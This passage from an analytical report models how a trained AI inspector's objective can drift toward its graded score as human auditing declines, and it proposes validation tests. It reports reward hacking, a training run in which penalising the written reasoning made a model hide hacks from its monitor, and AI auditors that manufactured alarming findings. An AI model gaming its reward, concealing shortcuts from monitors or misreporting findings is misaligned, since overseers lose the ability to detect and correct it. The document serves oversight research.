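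A manager who modelled the inspector with *w* fixed at 0 would conclude that auditing was a waste of money. In the run with training, however, the decline in auditing lets the inspector's objective shift and its misses grow. The example shows that a trained objective can be a stock in an ordinary system dynamics model and that leaving it out can reverse the forecast, but it doesn't show that this happens often.

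### What determines the long-run level of misses

In the long run, the inspector misses a share δ/*g* of the defects. Training speed affects only how long the plant takes to reach this level and how high misses rise on the way. The auditors determine the level, because misses have to be common enough to keep them checking. If *g* were 0.2, misses would settle at 10%, and if it were 0.04, at 50%.

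If *g* is no larger than δ, auditing never recovers. The equation for auditing can be written as

dc/dt = c × [g × w(1 − c) − δ]

The share missed, w(1 − c), is below 1 while any auditing remains. The recovery term in the brackets is therefore smaller than *g*, and so smaller than δ, which keeps the brackets negative. In this plant, even an inspector that missed every defect would not alarm people enough to offset their habit of checking less. Auditing falls toward zero, *w* rises toward 1, and eventually the inspector catches almost nothing.

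*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a similar relationship as a game between an AI system that solves problems and another that audits it. When the solver does good work, auditing becomes less worthwhile, because each audit lowers the auditor's reward and is less likely to find a bad answer. At equilibrium, the solver's rate of bad answers depends on the auditor's rewards and not on its own. For instance, if each audit subtracts 0.2 from the auditor's reward, a catch adds 1 and false alarms carry no extra penalty, the solver gives bad answers 20% of the time.

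In their game, however, this point generally isn't stable, so the two systems need not settle there. The inspection model does settle, because *w* can only rise. In these equations, a higher *w* never lowers the graded score, so training never pushes *w* back down.

This makes the damage easy to overlook. Suppose a new manager restores full auditing in month 87, when *w* is about 0.58. The inspector immediately catches every defect again, but *w* stays at 0.58. If auditing later slips to 90%, the inspector will miss about 6% of the defects at once, whereas in the first year it would have missed almost none. Højmark and colleagues give a similar reason why reward-seeking may be hard to remove: a model that correctly predicts its grader's preferences gets a high reward, so training has nothing to penalize.

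### Two ways to intervene

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists several ways to keep human oversight working, including regular practice without AI help and rotation between tasks. In the model, these would reduce δ. The paper also lists canaries, which are known items inserted to reveal hidden failures.

The plant could plant some missed defects for its auditors to find. If these equal a share *p* of all defects, and auditors react to them as they do to real ones, the equation becomes

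dc/dt = −δc + g × c × [w(1 − c) + p]

With *p* at 0.1, auditing settles at 90% and real misses at 10%. Planted misses replace real ones one for one. This requires many planted misses, though, and auditors who knew that most of the misses they found were planted might react less strongly.

The plant could also change the score. Agarwal and colleagues start from an argument by the economist Gary Becker that a rational offender weighs the gain from an offense against the chance of getting caught and the size of the penalty. A larger penalty can therefore make up for a smaller chance of detection. Here, the plant could multiply the credit for each confirmed catch by 1/c. When auditors check half the work, each confirmed catch counts double. The graded score becomes

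(1/c) × cq − q²/2 = q − q²/2

This is what an inspector maximizes if it values every defect. The two aims now lead to the same choice at any level of auditing, and training no longer pushes *w* up.

But when the inspector misses nothing, the auditors find nothing, so they keep checking less. By month 120 they check 9% of the work, and each confirmed catch has to count 11 times. The inspector's score then depends heavily on which few parts the auditors choose. Managers also have to know the real value of *c*, which is hard when auditors have started approving work without looking at it.

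Agarwal and colleagues recognized that stronger penalties can weaken auditing, so they kept adjusting the rewards of both systems during training. In experiments with a small language model, this reduced false answers on programming problems by as much as 52%.

### Assumptions about the aim

The biggest assumption is that someone knew which wrong aim to call *w*. The model allows the inspector to fail only by doing too little. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained AI systems to investigate other models for hidden behaviors. Under the first two scoring methods they tried, the systems instead learned to manufacture alarming findings or to announce conclusions they hadn't established. They got better results by having a judge compare pairs of investigations, and they had to include some models with no hidden behaviors to keep false alarms low.

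The inspection model could not represent a plant inspector that learned to report defects in good parts, because it has no stock for false alarms. The modeller could watch for a rise in missed defects for years without noticing that the plant was scrapping more and more good parts. A stock for false alarms would be easy to add, but someone would first have to think of this failure.

The model also assumes that training pushes *w* upward. If η is zero, the run with *w* fixed at 0 is the correct one. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the reward-seeking experiment on Olmo 3, an open language model, and did not see the increase that Højmark and colleagues had found. η may therefore differ between systems, and measuring it is a separate problem.

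Full auditing may be less protective than the equations imply. At *c* = 1 the score is the same for every *w*, so *w* stays where it is. But in *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, training can strengthen a habit that makes no difference to the reward, because the system already tended towards it. A modeller could represent this by adding a term to the equation for *w*, which would let the aim shift before auditing declined.

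### Many inspectors

An agent-based version would give each inspector its own *w* and each site its own *c*. Differences between sites matter because the push on *w* depends on the square of the unchecked share. Suppose auditors check 70% of the work on average. If they check 70% at every site, the square is 0.3² = 0.09. If they check everything at half the sites and 40% at the rest, the average square is 0.18. The auditors do the same amount of work in both cases, but the average push toward the wrong aim is twice as strong in the second, so a model that used only the average share checked would underestimate it.

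Chance would also make sites differ. Suppose each site has 50 defects a month. In month 24 of the run with training, auditors would discover an average of 0.7 misses per site, so at nearly half the sites they would discover none that month. Some sites would go several months without a discovery and let auditing decline further, while others would have a bad month early and recover.

How the inspectors' aims change depends on how the plant trains them. If it trains each one separately, *w* can rise gradually in each, as in the equations above. Suppose instead that every inspector has one of the two pure aims, and the plant replaces poor scorers with copies of good ones. *w* is then the share of inspectors that care only about their scores. An inspector that values every defect scores c − ½ and one that cares only about its score gets c²/2, so the second kind leads by (1 − c)²/2. Under the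 replicator equation, its share grows at the rate

dw/dt = k × w(1 − w) × (1 − c)²/2

where *k* is the speed of replacement. The squared gap appears again, but the growth is now also proportional to *w*, so an aim that no inspector starts with can't spread, as Soubki and colleagues found. If one in a hundred has it, its share rises slowly for a long time and then quickly.

The inspectors would often be copies of one trained system. In *Alignment by Socialization*, all copies of an agent follow the same policy, although they may act differently. Every site then shares one *w*, and retraining on pooled records lets weak auditing at one site change the inspector everywhere.

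Two plants of equal size share an inspector. The strict plant always audits every inspection, and the lax plant always audits 40%. After five years, *w* reaches about 0.42. The inspector then misses 25% of defects at the lax plant and none at the strict plant, so the strict plant's managers may decide that they can safely audit less. If they cut auditing to 70%, the inspector immediately misses about 12.5% of their defects, although they had seen no sign of a problem in their own records.

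## Data and tests for a drift model with a trained component

The strict plant's records were accurate, but its managers could still draw the wrong conclusion from them. A modeller who fitted a simulation to those records could make the same mistake. Modellers therefore run other tests too, and most of these come before checking whether the model matches past data.

### How modellers test a simulation

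Barlas (1994), in *Model validation in System Dynamics*, recommends checking the equations before running the model. Each equation should agree with what people know about the organization, its constants should have sensible values, and its two sides should have the same units.

Extreme-condition tests are useful because most people can say what a plant would do with no staff at all, while few can say what it would do if its workload rose by 5%. The inspection model fails one of these tests because auditing and the inspector's catches can both fall to almost nothing. If a real plant shipped nearly every defect, its customers would complain, but the model's equation for auditing has no term for complaints. Until someone adds one, the model is unsuitable for a plant in that condition.

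Barlas extends sensitivity analysis by asking whether the real organization would be just as sensitive to the same parameters. Another test is to simulate a known change in a real organization and check whether the simulated behavior changes as the real behavior did.

The modeller compares the simulation with past behavior only after checking the equations, because a model with wrong equations can still reproduce a history, as Rahmandad and Sterman's epidemic equations did. The comparison covers patterns such as trends and the time between peaks rather than the exact value on each date. System dynamics modellers want "right behavior for the right reasons", so they reject a model if one of its equations conflicts with a known cause, even if its output fits the history.

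Standard statistical tests are of limited use here because they assume independent data, and this month's risk depends heavily on last month's. Also, finding no difference between the model and the data, which is the result the modeller hopes for, is only weak support for the model, as with the ground crew audits.

Agent-based models need testing at two levels. Modellers can check a worker's decision rule against interviews and observation, as Sharpanskykh and Haest did with ground crews, and the group's behavior against audits or accident rates. Chance makes every run different, so modellers compare the real record with the spread of results from many runs. But a real organization has only one history, and if the spread is wide, almost any history will fall inside it.

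A model is less likely to pass a test by accident when it must predict data that nobody used to build it. Researchers have rarely tested the drift models this way. The confidence trap's constants were set to match known cases, and the NASA team took its early warning indicators from simulated curves. Researchers who study trained networks can run such tests more easily. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes a detector for harmful changes during further training. The researchers calibrated it on one set of saved networks and tested it on 468 others. Most of the traits that helped detection in one language model mattered less in another, so a detector that passes on one system may still need recalibrating for another.

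### Three explanations of one record

Suppose a plant estimates from customer returns that its AI inspector missed 5% of defects in the first year, 10% in the second and 15% in the third. In the inspection model, the share missed is *w*(1 − *c*), the weight on the graded score times the unchecked share of the work. At least three explanations with invented numbers fit this record perfectly:

- The auditors check less. *w* is always 0.5, and *c* falls from 90% to 80% to 70%.
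- The objective shifts. *c* is always 50%, and retraining raises *w* from 0.1 to 0.2 to 0.3.
- The record improves. The inspector has always missed 15%, but at first customers returned only a third of the defective parts, then two thirds, then all of them.

The explanations disagree about the fourth year, and about what the plant should do:

| Explanation | No change in policy | Auditing held at its current level | Retraining stopped |
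|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors check less | 20% missed | 15% missed | 20% missed |
| Objective shifts | 20% missed | 20% missed | 15% missed |
| Record improves | 15% missed | 15% missed | 15% missed |

Each of the two policies works under one explanation and does nothing under the other two. Another year of returns could rule out the third explanation, but it would not distinguish between the first two, which both predict 20% if nothing changes. Counting the parts that auditors actually checked would distinguish between them immediately.

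### When insight is enough

Modellers often reply that they are not trying to forecast. For Barlas, a model is valid if it is useful for its purpose. In *Towards a behavioural system dynamics*, Lane and Rouwette (2023) describe that purpose as adding structure to "messy" situations and supporting an organization's thinking. Shire, Jun and Robinson add in *The Application of System Dynamics Modelling to System Safety Improvement* that modellers can build successful models from limited data and handle the uncertainty with sensitivity analysis.

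This reply is good enough when every model that fits the record supports the same action. Counting the parts that auditors check makes sense under all three explanations, because it takes little effort and helps to tell them apart. The reply also applies to models that people use to work out what their own theory implies.

It is not good enough for a manager who has to choose between paying for more auditing and stopping retraining. Recommending either one means forecasting that there will be fewer misses with it than without it. Sensitivity analysis inside a single model doesn't solve this. A modeller who believes the first explanation can rerun the model with a thousand values of *w*, but retraining will have no effect in any of those runs, because the model has no equation that lets *w* change.

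### What exists on AI developers

AI developers train such systems and also use them in their own work, so they are obvious organizations to model. Barkett, Graham and colleagues argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) that these companies are already prone to drift. Normalization of deviance is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for how a practice that breaks a safety norm comes to seem normal because no disaster follows.

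Barkett and colleagues take four mechanisms from the Challenger launch, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes:

- Production pressure makes people who urge caution prove their case.
- People treat earlier successes as evidence of safety.
- Divisions within the organization keep warnings from those who could act on them.
- Overseers gradually lose their independence.

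They then find signs of all four at the leading AI companies. For example, these companies largely define, carry out and enforce their own safety evaluations, much as Boeing employees did certification work for the aviation regulator.

The argument gives good reasons to look for drift, but it can't measure drift. Like Rasmussen's cases, all three of these are disasters. Barkett and colleagues point out that the three therefore cannot show how often drift ends badly, and concede that "consistency is not proof". A company that rewrites its safety policy may be lowering its standards or learning from experience.

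To tell learning from normalization, they propose coding successive versions of the companies' policies and comparing the dates of changes with other events. Changes due to learning should follow new safety information, while changes due to normalization should follow moves by competitors. This could separate justified changes from lapses, which the equation for an eroding goal cannot do. But a rival's release can be both kinds of event, because it puts pressure on the company to hurry and also reveals what such systems can do and how dangerous they are.

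There seems to be no published simulation of safety drift inside an AI developer. Barkett and colleagues describe their contribution as conceptual. The closest work is *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. The researchers reproduced the effect of their experimental conditions with a model of four competing strategies, two of which depend on what the opponent does. They concluded that fear of falling behind can lead to unsafe choices even where a taste for risk does not. Their model of rivalry between developers could supply the production pressure in a drift model, but it contains no staff, audits or standards that could slip.

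### Saved checkpoints

Modellers can reload a checkpoint, a snapshot of a network saved during training, ask it the same question 500 times, and then rerun the training that followed under different conditions. The network has no memory of earlier tests. Human organizations can't be studied this way, since nobody can restore the NASA of 1995 and rerun its next five years with a larger budget.

During training, for instance, Reflection asked every tenth checkpoint 600 factual questions and recorded how often the model answered correctly, answered wrongly or declined. This let the company see when the model became more likely to decline instead of guessing.

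The same report shows that such measurements can depend on how long the model is set to reason. Before this training, the model often declined questions when set to reason briefly, but when set to reason at length, it gave wrong answers to 41% of those questions. After training, the figure was 12%. A modeller who tested only brief reasoning would have missed most of this improvement.

Models with equal scores can also improve at different rates under the same training. Reflection rewrote some of the examples it used before reinforcement learning to make their reasoning more concise. This did not change the model's starting score for conversation, but the version trained on the rewritten examples improved much faster under an identical training recipe. A drift model that records only the score would predict the same path for both versions.

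Checkpoints also contain nothing about the people around the network, such as whether reviewers are tired or managers have stopped reading test results. A company may save hundreds of checkpoints in four weeks, but its habits change over years.

### Assessors and incident reports

Outside assessors could supply some of the missing information. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced employee-like access for six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's reports. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations, including METR and Apollo Research. These assessors work within an agreed scope and publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

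Assessors inside a company could record quantities that modellers of drift usually have to guess: how many evaluations finish before a release, how often a worrying result delays one, and how long staff spend reviewing an AI system's work. These arrangements are too new to have produced a long series of data. They also depend on the companies' permission, whereas Barkett and colleagues recommend evaluators who have access without the developer's cooperation and get their funding elsewhere. The assessors can drift too, since years of friendly work with a company could make them more trusting, like the regulator in the confidence trap. Modellers would need the assessors to keep the same definitions from year to year and to publish routine figures as well as alarming ones.

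New laws will produce a different kind of record, the incident report. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, allows 72 hours. A report can show how one failure happened, but the number of serious incidents is a poor measure of drift because there should be few of them.

Suppose a developer averages two reportable incidents a year, and they occur independently. In about one year in seven, it will have four or more by chance alone. If the danger doubles, so that the average is four, there is still a 24% chance of two or fewer in the next year. Regulators would need many years of reports, or reports from many similar companies, to notice the change. The count also depends on what companies detect and choose to classify as an incident, so a rise may mean monitoring has improved.

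### An indicator that improved while the behavior got worse

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning sometimes includes statements that the model is about to take a shortcut. These statements seem well suited to serve as an early warning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well.

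*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures on reward hacking from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. The figures come from a small run that was not part of any production model, so they do not describe Argon itself.

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Down 61% |
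| Features of the solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

If a drift model receives only the first figure, and the tendency to take shortcuts starts at 100, the model puts it at 39 by the end of training. The modeller would conclude that the penalty works and forecast that more of the same training will remove most of the remaining shortcuts. If the simulated company bases its auditing on the 39, it will audit less.

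The solutions suggest the opposite. If their features are a fair guide to the number of hacks, the tendency rose from 100 to 126. On that assumption, hacks not mentioned in the reasoning roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to about 46, while mentioned hacks fell only from about 89 to 80. So most of the 61% drop probably came from the model writing less about its hacks rather than mentioning fewer of them.

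How often a monitor sees shortcuts in the model's reasoning depends on how often the model takes them and how freely it writes about them. Training had changed both, and the two effects cannot be separated using a record of the reasoning alone. Incident reports have the same problem at the company that rewards workers for reporting few incidents.

Google also had a comparable run in which the scoring process no longer had access to the reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This works like Barlas's test with a changed organization. The result is what a modeller would expect if the penalty on the reasoning had caused the decline in mentions. If the trained model had simply been growing less inclined to take shortcuts, mentions should have kept falling without the penalty.

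### A test that would count

A modeller who claims that a trained objective shifts should be able to predict something that a model with a fixed objective gets wrong. Checkpoints make such a test possible:

1. Choose a behavior and the exact conditions for measuring it before looking at the later checkpoints. For the inspector, this could be the share of defects it misses when it expects auditors to check half its work.
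2. Measure the behavior in the finished work, not in what the system writes about it. Repeat the measurement with the inspector expecting a full audit. If misses rise there too, it may have lost skill instead of changing its aim.
3. Fit two models to the early checkpoints. In one, the objective is fixed and behavior changes only when conditions change. In the other, training can move the objective.
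4. Predict the later checkpoints with both, and also with a straight line through the early readings. Without the line, the second model could win merely because it allows a trend.
5. Repeat the test on a new training run with a different level of auditing, without refitting anything.

As an example, suppose auditors check half the work throughout training. The inspector misses 0% of defects at the start, 3.6% after six months and 7.0% after a year. A full audit reveals no loss of skill. The three methods then predict very different results for month 60:

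| Method | Predicted share missed |
|---|---|
| Objective fixed at its average early value | 3.5% |
| Objective moves by the equation in the inspection model | 26% |
| Straight line | 35% |

A result near 26% would support the equation. A result near 35% would mean the objective may well be shifting but the equation for it is wrong. A result near 4% would suggest that the early rise was noise. If the fixed objective predicts as well as the moving one across several runs, modellers should keep the fixed one because it is simpler.

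Modellers could start with the small language model trained by Soubki and colleagues, who measured every five updates how strongly it followed wrong hints. Each run lasted 100 updates, and there were three runs at each of five levels of hint accuracy. A modeller could fit the replicator equation to the first 50 updates and predict the rest, or fit it to the runs with 50% accurate hints and predict the runs with 75% accurate hints.

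Reflection has done something similar on a much larger model. The company predicted how common a behavior would become during reinforcement learning, based on how common it was beforehand and how much more reward it earned than the alternatives. Reflection fitted a constant in the formula on one training run and reused it on others.

A test of this kind covers only the trained component. To test a whole drift model, modellers would have to fit it to a developer's first year of audit records and released versions, and then predict the second year's. Embedded assessors could keep the second year's records sealed until the modellers had published their predictions.
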